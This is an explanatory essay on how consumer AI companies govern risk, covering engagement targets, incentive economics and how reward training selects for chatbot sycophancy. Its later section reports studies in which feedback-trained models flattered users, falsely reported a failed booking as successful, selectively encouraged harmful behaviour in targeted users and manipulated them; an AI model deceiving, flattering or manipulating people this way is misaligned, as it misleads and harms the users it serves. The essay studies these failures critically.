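# Risk governance and safety culture in companies that ship consumer AI features

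## The companies, their AI features and the meaning of foreseeable harm

A consumer AI feature is an AI function that a company offers directly to the public, such as a chatbot, a companion character, an image tool or an automatic summary. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more than a billion people have started using such features. Some have been seriously harmed while using them, and in at least some cases employees had foreseen the danger. How a company responds to a foreseen danger depends on its risk governance, meaning the roles, rules and decision rights by which it identifies, accepts, reduces or refuses risk. It also depends on its safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals.

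### Features, companies and users

General-purpose chatbots answer questions, write, plan and chat. The best known are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, made by xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division. A companion chatbot is one that people treat as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker designed it for that. Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, and Replika built their businesses on companionship. The line between the two types is blurred, and JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, rejects it as a basis for policy because both have the same underlying models and risky design features. Chatbots now often include image tools and summaries too. Some newer features act without waiting for a question. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that watch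 a household's bills or look for flats, and that "find ways to help before you ask". OpenAI opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026.

Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts ChatGPT at about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom roughly one in twelve pays. Google's parent company, Alphabet, says that the Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). (A weekly and a monthly count are not comparable. Someone who opens Gemini once a month is in Alphabet's figure, and a ChatGPT user with the same habit would be missing from most of OpenAI's weekly ones.)

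Surveys allow the products to be compared by how many people use them, at least in the United States. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that the polling organisation Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. The adult shares below come from Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). The teenage shares come from an earlier Pew survey, as reported in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

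| Chatbot | Company | Adults who ever use it, February 2026 | Teenagers who ever use it, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini | Google | 24% | 23% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 17% | 14% |
| Meta AI | Meta | 14% | 20% |
| Grok | xAI | 8% | – |
| Claude | Anthropic | 6% | 3% |
| Character.AI | Character.AI | 3% | 9% |

Character.AI is small, but its share among teenagers is three times its share among adults. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, and about three in ten use them every day. Younger children use them too, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), based on a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, reports that 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds use them. Nearly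 half of the teenagers in the survey use AI in their free time at least once a week, but only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot".

It is harder to say how many teenagers turn to chatbots for comfort, because the figure depends on the survey question. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun and 12% for emotional support. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) cites a finding by the charity Common Sense Media that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly. A teenager who chats with a fictional character on Character.AI for fun may well be counted in the 72% but not in the 12%.

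### The harms

Six kinds of harm recur in news reports, lawsuits and legislation. A chatbot may encourage self-harm or give a suicidal person practical details. It may reinforce delusions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes an accountant whom ChatGPT told that he lived in a computer simulation. Some users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Some features produce sexual content involving minors, in role-play or in pictures, and some image tools let people make non-consensual sexual images of real people. Chatbots and automatic summaries also present false information as fluently as true information. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

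### Four cases of foresight

Foreseeable harm is harm that a reasonably careful company could have anticipated before release. Harm is foreseen when someone inside the company did anticipate it. Memos and messages can sometimes settle whether harm was foreseen, but deciding whether it was foreseeable requires a judgement about what proper care would have turned up. Courts have their own tests of foreseeability, which may differ from this usage. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, she had asked the company's language model questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance.

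Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically it is described. JCOTS notes that even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given prompt, so nobody in 2020 could have foreseen a particular sentence to a particular teenager in 2025. But Krueger did foresee the general harm, that vulnerable people would trust a model nobody had trained to help them. In court, a company will tend to prefer the narrow description and a plaintiff the broad one. The useful description is probably one that somebody could have acted on by running a test, adding a safeguard or holding the feature back. What rivals already do is a fair guide to what a company could have done. Anthropic had a test in 2022 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI had none ready in April 2025, when it withdrew an update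 to its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy.

In a hypothetical example, a company wants people to open its chatbot more often, so it adds an evening check-in. At nine o'clock, the chatbot sends a cheerful message about something from the user's recent conversations. A sixteen-year-old who is recovering from an eating disorder receives a message encouraging her fasting, and she relapses.

The harm is *unforeseeable* if the company took proper care and still could not have known. Suppose the company had blocked check-ins about food and weight and had tested the block, but the girl and two friends use "chess practice" as a private code for skipping a meal. The chatbot congratulates her on a full week of chess practice.

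The harm is *foreseeable but missed* if the company built no block because nobody had considered the effect of a cheerful reminder based on a conversation about dieting. An afternoon of testing the feature on made-up users would have exposed the problem.

Suppose that a tester does spend that afternoon, and writes a memo. The head of product reads it, judges that the problem will affect few users and that a fix would take two months, and launches. Any resulting harm is *foreseen and accepted*. Accepting a risk is not always wrong, since a company that refused every risk would release nothing, but it does mean that someone with authority knew about the problem and chose to launch anyway.

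In another case, the tester writes the same memo, but her manager files it under known issues. The slide at the launch meeting shows a green tick next to "safety", and the head of product approves the feature without ever having heard of the flaw. The harm was *foreseen but not passed on to the decision-maker*.

The girl cannot tell from her phone whether the company missed the problem, accepted it or lost it in a manager's files, but each failure needs a different remedy. More testing helps only if nobody looked. If the head of product knew and launched anyway, the problem is who has the right to refuse a launch. If the memo stopped at a manager, the problem is the reporting lines. These last two cases overlap in real companies, because an executive who lets it be known that she would rather not hear about problems so close to a launch has in effect accepted them.

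### From idea to release

The company first trains a chat model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of writing. At that point the model can imitate almost any writer and has no settled manner of its own. Much of its manner comes from later training with a reward signal. The model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over a very large number of repetitions, these adjustments give the model new habits. The scores may come from paid raters, from a second model that imitates those raters, or from the thumbs-up button that users press. If flattering answers get even slightly more approval, the model learns to flatter without anyone writing a rule in favour of it.

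An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Suppose 100,000 people get the current chatbot and another 100,000 get a new version, and 41% of the first group and 42% of the second come back the next day. Chance alone decided who got which version, so the new version almost certainly caused the extra visits.

The same test is poor at catching rare harm, even when someone looks for it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or 560,000 out of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. In a test group of 100,000, that would be about 70 people. If a new version raised the number by a fifth, the test would find about 84. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the company would see nothing wrong. Released to all 800 million users, that version would add 112,000 people to the count.

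The order of steps before release varies by company, but the outline is fairly standard. Someone proposes a feature, often with a business target attached. A team builds it, trains or adapts a model for it, and tests it for ability and safety. Outside testers known as red teamers may try to make it misbehave. A small share of users then get it in an A/B test. A feature's launch review is the set of tests and approvals it must pass before release. A blocking criterion is any result or objection that stops the release until someone resolves it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the process for one ChatGPT update. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, tried those on users, and passed the favourite to the team in charge of the chatbot's tone for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

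After release, staff monitor usage and complaints and can still withdraw the feature, but they mainly find the problems they search for. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

### How far to trust the evidence

Nearly all of this happens in private, and some of the sources outsiders rely on are more trustworthy than others. A company's own account of what went wrong is most believable where it embarrasses the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a fault it had no motive to invent. Companies' statements about how many users are affected deserve more suspicion.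 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Clinicians told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who are among the most at risk, could be 5% to 15% of the population. A company also chooses whom to count. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but the analysis excludes everyone under 18.

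Internal documents that come out in court are usually the best evidence of who knew what and when, because people wrote them before they knew how things would end. But lawyers choose which pages to quote, and a memo in a file does not prove that the decision-maker read it. Without that proof, it is often unclear whether the decision-maker accepted the risk or never received the warning.

Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the written record. Hill and Valentino-DeVries spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some talked with the company's approval and others anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs, so they faced different pressures. It helps to check how many people support each claim. Four employees said that users had preferred the ill-fated GPT-4o update in A/B tests, while the report that the tone team thought it "felt off" rests on one member of that team. After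 a disaster, people can also easily misremember a vague unease as a warning.

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, sets out one side's case before anyone has tested it, and some parts are stronger than others. The Raine complaint, which NYU Stern quotes, reproduces messages from Adam's conversations that a court can check against OpenAI's records. It also contains the claim that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed". That is an inference about the company's intentions, and no judge or jury will rule on it if the parties settle.

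Experiments are the best way to establish cause, though usually for a narrower question than the one people care about. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long experiment with 981 people recruited to use it daily. To their surprise, talking to the chatbot by voice made no difference. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use does damage. JCOTS similarly finds that chatbot use correlates with emotional harm across the research in general, but that there is still little evidence of cause that would hold for whole populations.

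Public cases are also mostly failures, which biases any conclusion drawn from them. Injuries can lead to lawsuits and news stories, but companies seldom announce that they have dropped a dangerous feature, and warnings that proved groundless rarely become public. Public cases can therefore show how a release goes wrong, but not how often releases go wrong or how often worried employees turn out to be right. Suppose investigators examined ten harmful launches and found that staff had objected to every one. If staff had also objected to nearly all the harmless launches, their objections could have done very little to help executives tell which launches were dangerous. For most of these companies, nobody outside knows how many harmless launches drew an objection.

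## How revenue becomes a product target

A team that builds a chatbot feature usually has a number to raise, and that number usually derives from the company's income. Subscription income grows if more people sign up, the price rises or fewer people cancel. Executives pick the factor they think staff can change within a few months. Often that is retention, the share of users, or of paying subscribers, who remain after a set period. But it takes months to learn whether a change has reduced cancellations, and the team wants an answer in two weeks. So it uses a quicker measure that tends to correlate with retention, such as whether a user comes back the next day. This is a measure of engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, counted in visits, messages or time. An engineer who compares two versions of a chatbot this way is using a measure that is only indirectly linked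 to income.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected. They were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and didn't see why it mattered whether anyone used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

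### What each source of income rewards

| Source of income | What it rewards | The ideal user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriptions | Retention | Someone who never cancels |
| Advertising | Time spent, and questions about things to buy | Someone who asks often and has money to spend |
| In-app purchases | Intensity of attachment | Someone who keeps paying for one character's attention |
| Free use to win market share | Growth | Anyone who might otherwise choose a rival |

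Subscription companies have a reason to encourage frequent use, because people who stop opening an app tend to stop paying for it. This is true even though light users are more profitable for as long as they stay subscribed. Someone who uses the app for five minutes a month pays the same fee as someone who uses it for five hours a day, and costs the company far less in computing.

OpenAI earns most of its money from subscriptions and sales to businesses. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to anonymous sources cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. (Annualised revenue extrapolates from a recent period to twelve months. OpenAI projects about $35 billion for 2026 as a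 whole.) Customers had not increased their spending, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. If existing customers won't spend more, growth has to come from new ones or from advertisers.

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts annualised advertising income at $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, the chief financial officer, later gave figures of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion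 after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. The $2 billion figure is the safer guide, since Cyber Monday comes once a year. It is about 4% of OpenAI's income, and less than $2 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. A subscriber at $20 a month brings in $240 a year.

Advertising gives a company a reason to close that gap by showing people more advertisements. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand views in ChatGPT fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, which means that earning as much as a month's subscription now takes 800 views instead of 333. However, OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software for a business. An advertiser would presumably pay more to appear beside one question about accounting software than beside a long conversation about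 loneliness. Chatbot advertising may therefore reward long use less than advertising in a social feed does, though the business is too new for anyone to be sure.

Meta depends far more heavily on advertising, which brought in about $161 billion of its roughly $165 billion in revenue in 2024. Its accounts give no separate figure for Meta AI. A chatbot inside Instagram or Facebook can be worth having even if it earns nothing itself, provided it keeps people in an app that shows ads.

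Character.AI and Replika are private companies that don't publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of their income comes from their most devoted users. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages early in its history, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal tendencies. A company that looked only at income would take that distress as a sign that attached users would pay.

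### When only growth is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing. Similarly, a chatbot company can measure its growth but cannot measure much of its safety work, so employees rewarded for growth may spend less time on safety.

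Suppose a product team divides its effort between growth (task 1) and safety (task 2). The company pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α₁, for each unit of measured growth. It cannot measure safety at all. The reward that serves the company best is then:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the company of a little more growth work, and B₂ is the value of a little more safety work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the team does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much growth work adds to the burden of safety work. The team's aversion to risk is r, and σ₁² is the variance due to chance in the growth measure.

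In the formula, C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of safety work the team drops for each extra unit of growth work. The team isn't rewarded for safety work, so it does only as much as it is willing to do without a reward. An extra unit of growth work makes the next unit of safety work more burdensome by C₁₂. The team then cuts safety work by C₁₂/C₂₂, which returns the burden to its previous level. The numerator is therefore the value of growth work minus the value of the safety work it displaces.

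Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of growth work is worth $100 to the company, an hour of safety work is worth $120, and each extra hour on growth displaces half an hour on safety. The net gain from an hour of growth work is then $100 minus $60, so the company should reward that hour at $40 if the growth measure is perfectly accurate. If safety work is worth $200 an hour, the best reward is zero, and above that the company should penalise growth. Random error in the growth measure increases the formula's denominator, which moves the best reward closer to zero. A company that pays the full $100 regardless will get more growth and less safety than it wants, even if nobody on the team is careless.

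Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider jobs in which a worker can spend any hour equally well on a measured task or an unmeasured one. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus, because any bonus for the measured task would draw all of the worker's attention to it. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for engineers who care about what they build.

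One remedy in the paper is to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and to offer strong rewards only for the measurable ones. This supports having a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on growth. Another remedy is to restrict what people may do when it is too hard to reward them for doing the right thing. A launch review can serve as such a restriction.

The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured results, whereas a product target often works through praise and promotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a period of up to about a year. Its conclusion also depends on the two tasks competing. If a team learns from the same interviews why people leave and who is getting hurt, C₁₂ can be negative, and a stronger reward for growth will then produce more safety work. But the model may understate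 the conflict in chatbots, because its tasks compete only for people's effort. When the warmth that brings users back also harms some of them, hiring more staff won't remove the conflict.

The model explains how a company that wants safety can end up with too little of it. Its most important limitation is that B₂ measures only what safety is worth to the company. If other people bear nearly all of the harm, B₂ is small, and the optimal reward for growth under the formula is strong.

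### A release decision with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. It builds a warmer version of its chatbot that raises retention by one percentage point. That keeps 100,000 more people paying $240 a year, which adds $24 million in revenue. The new version also causes 50 extra severe harms a year, such as suicide attempts and psychotic episodes. At $5 million each, these cost society $250 million.

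The company will not pay all of that. Some families never sue, some cannot prove what caused the harm, and others settle for a fraction of their loss. If the company expects to pay 5% of the total, or $12.5 million, it launches and comes out $11.5 million ahead. It breaks even at 9.6% of the $250 million, or $24 million. The company launches if it expects to pay less than that, even though launching the chatbot harms the same 50 people whatever share it pays.

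The company's decision is sensitive to the assumptions. The $24 million is revenue, and if serving the extra subscribers costs half of that, the gain is only $12 million. The company that expects to pay $12.5 million then narrowly decides against the launch. The comparison for society is much less sensitive, because even if the extra subscribers valued the chatbot at twice what they paid, the benefit would be $48 million, less than a fifth of the harm.

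A real company would also find it hard to estimate the harm in this calculation, because A/B tests are poor at catching rare harm. Here, even a year-long test on 100,000 people would be expected to produce only half a case, though it would clearly show the gain in retention. The people deciding on the launch would have a firm estimate of the $24 million but perhaps only a tester's worry as evidence of the harm.

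The product team has even less reason to hesitate, because its target is based on how many subscribers stay, while the legal bills come out of another department's budget years later. Unless someone deliberately considers retention and legal costs together, the team makes its recommendation without accounting for those costs.

### Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It was less validating than its predecessor and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend.

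That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Platformer also reported the goal and noted that ChatGPT usage had been flat since the summer.

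Around the same time, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He announced that ChatGPT could have more personality again and that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. The order of events doesn't prove that the growth target caused this loosening, though competition very probably played a part. A team can also raise daily use by 5% with faster answers or better pictures, and the memo may have included a safety goal, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries name only one of its goals. They do establish that the head of the product told staff that a safer model had a popularity problem and set a numerical target for daily use.

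His explanation may also have been wrong or incomplete. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July 2025 to a reported 650 million in October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. Google had released a popular image generator in August, and some of the users OpenAI was worried about losing probably just wanted to make pictures.

In early December Altman raised the alert to "code red". TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* describes how he paused work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference the alert would force the company to "focus". The company was losing money, but it put off a new source of income to protect its audience.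 That makes sense if users who leave now are hard to win back, because the company loses both subscription and advertising revenue from them. The same risk of losing users discourages caution, so a company might accept a safer, less warm chatbot if its rivals did the same, but not dare to go first.

The pressure has continued, but OpenAI is not about to run out of money. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it holds $130 billion. That would last almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026. But it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and investors paying for future growth will want evidence that the company is growing.

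### Usefulness and reputation

In response to the charge that OpenAI chases engagement, its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". She is surely right about much of what people do with chatbots. A programmer whose code keeps failing will go elsewhere, so retention is a better measure of whether a chatbot helps with coding than the judgment of any panel of experts.

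Retention is a poor guide to whether a product is good for people when they can come to need one that is bad for them. The accountant who believed he lived in a simulation had reason to return to the chatbot that had told him so. A useful answer can also reduce visits, since it may settle the matter. Return rates also don't show what a visit replaced. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 in which ChatGPT was to be a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction, among other things. Usage figures look the same whether an evening with a chatbot replaced time on a search engine or time with a friend. To tell the difference, a company would have to ask people, preferably some weeks later, whether they were glad they had spent the time that way.

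The other defence is that harmful products lose customers in the long run, so a company that cares about its profits will take care of its users. This pressure sometimes works. Poor reviews of GPT-6.2 seem to be part of why OpenAI's income stopped growing. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update that flattered users within days, because users could see the flattery for themselves and mocked it.

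Reputation protects people best when faults are easy to see and customers can easily leave. In the invented launch, the company that expected to pay 5% came out $11.5 million ahead. If the harms were certain to become public and just one subscriber in 200 left for a year as a result, the company would lose $12 million in subscriptions, more than it gained from the launch. If the company thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of the story coming out, one subscriber in 20 would have to leave to deter the company.

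However, many of the harms in question are rare enough that a typical subscriber never encounters one, and it can take a lawsuit to connect them with the product at all. The people most at risk may be the product's most loyal users. When someone uses an image tool to make a sexual picture of a classmate, the customer is satisfied and the victim has no subscription to cancel. With GPT-5, some customers objected to the change that made the product safer, so market pressure worked against safety.

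Reputation may not matter much to a product team, even when it matters to the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat customer goodwill as an asset that is hard to measure, and argue that strong rewards for sales are safest when the person who earns them also owns the asset. In their fast-food example, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A product manager with a quarterly growth target has incentives like the franchisee's but doesn't own the goodwill. Company shares give her only a small stake in the company's reputation, and she may have changed jobs by the time a case reaches court.

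Sales to businesses probably give AI companies a stronger financial reason to make their products safe. A hospital or a school district can ask for test results before it signs, and has to satisfy its own lawyers. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised income from such customers doubled in the third quarter of 2026. But a hospital will ask about the product it is buying, which may have different settings and safeguards from the one a sixteen-year-old uses at home.

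## How engagement measures change a model's behaviour

Users' approval can form part of the reward signal during training, and the company can also use it in an A/B test to choose which finished version to release. If the winning version is more flattering than the others, the company has selected for flattery, even though nobody trained for it.

### Mixing reward signals

A company rarely trains a chatbot on a single score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several questions behind the company's reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training combines the signals in a weighted sum, so the influence of each depends on the weights of the others.

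Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The company's main training signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has all the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.2. If the user ratings get a share *w* of the weight, the lead shrinks to 0.2 − 0.6*w*. At a share of 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.08. At one third the two answers tie, and above that the training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

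OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. It believes that several changes, including a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the business-plan example, a company could add two signals that both favour flattery, each with 20% of the weight. Either would pass a test on its own, but together they have 40% of the weight, which is enough for the flattering answer to score higher.

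*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment on a model with about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When the researchers trained the model only on an "information" score, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than expected, its measured sycophancy rose by 0.24. Sycophancy fell by 0.19 when they gave equal weight to a second score, for predictions about the answers. They could not fully explain why the second score helped.

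Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight preference for agreement in the reward becomes a strong habit in the model. They start from a standard result about idealised training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β·r)

In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief earns the same reward, and every answer that corrects the user earns slightly less, by an amount Δ. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β·Δ), where β is how strongly training pushes the model away from its old behaviour in pursuit of reward. If a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training and the raters' bias makes Δ 0.5, training with β at 2 will raise agreement to 40%. With the same bias and β at 4, agreement will rise to 65%.

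The equation also implies that a model that never agrees with a particular false belief won't start, because the equation multiplies the existing probability of agreement, which is zero. The danger is greatest for questions on which the model already agrees some of the time. Even when corrections earn more on average, strong training can increase sycophancy if a few flattering answers earn exceptionally high rewards. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty for agreement that would prevent this training from increasing it. To apply the penalty, a company needs software that can detect when a user is wrong, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for one person's account of a quarrel with her sister.

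User feedback can teach a model worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained Meta model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot to support their drug use, violence or theft and rewarded it when it did, so it learned to encourage them.

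The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew about them, and encouraged them while still giving the other 98% proper advice. Mixing safety examples into the training did little good, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do, without showing that any commercial chatbot has behaved this way. The 2% result does mean that the problem could occur even if most real users gave sensible feedback.

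*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the stated goal of increasing the breadth and depth of engagement. Paid raters ranked answers by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes, and used these predictions to help choose training examples. It relied mainly on the raters because data from users were noisy. That was probably wise, since users may also keep sending messages because they are upset.

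Meta compared each new version of its AI characters with the old one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions it tested this way increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta also filtered its data for safety, and the characters became better at following their instructions.

### Choosing the version that wins

Selection can have a large effect even if the differences between versions are accidental. Suppose engineers make ten versions of a chatbot that vary slightly in how flattering they are, and the correlation between flattery and users' return rate is 0.5. If the variation follows a bell curve, the version with the highest return rate will on average be about 0.77 standard deviations more flattering than the average of the ten. Now suppose the engineers make ten more versions from each winner. After five rounds, the chatbot is nearly four standard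 deviations more flattering than the original, and no one could trace the change to a line in the training code.

A company that stopped training on thumbs-up clicks would remove only part of the pressure towards engagement, because it could still choose between versions by their popularity in A/B tests. The withdrawn GPT-4o update was trained on user feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it also did best in the A/B test. Safety tests remove the versions that fail them, but a company that selects by popularity would still choose the most popular version that passes.

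### Do people prefer flattery?

Training and selection will produce flattery only if users reward it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed the person's behaviour or disapproved of it. People given the endorsing chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

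The researchers found similar effects in 1,605 people who read answers about invented quarrels. Readers who thought an answer came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. None of these experiments had a neutral chatbot, so they can't separate people's attraction to praise from their dislike of being told off.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

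In a longer experiment, the same team randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. The sycophantic group reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. But they spent as much time with other people, were no less intellectually humble and felt no worse overall. The average effect of everyday use may be smaller, because the researchers picked topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. It could also be larger, because many commercial chatbots retain information from past conversations and those in the experiment did not.

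The newest experiment suggests that users penalise candour more than they reward extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the same OpenAI model under four sets of instructions. When a simulated user pressed it to accept wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. The researchers then randomly assigned each of nearly 400 people one of the four versions, to discuss politics or get feedback on an email. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the two sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one.

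The study had only about 50 people per version in each task, so it could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. If the pattern holds, A/B tests do more to discourage companies from fixing a sycophantic chatbot than to make it more sycophantic. The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, and a company that made it more accurate would see its ratings fall. Something similar happened when some ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5 was cold.

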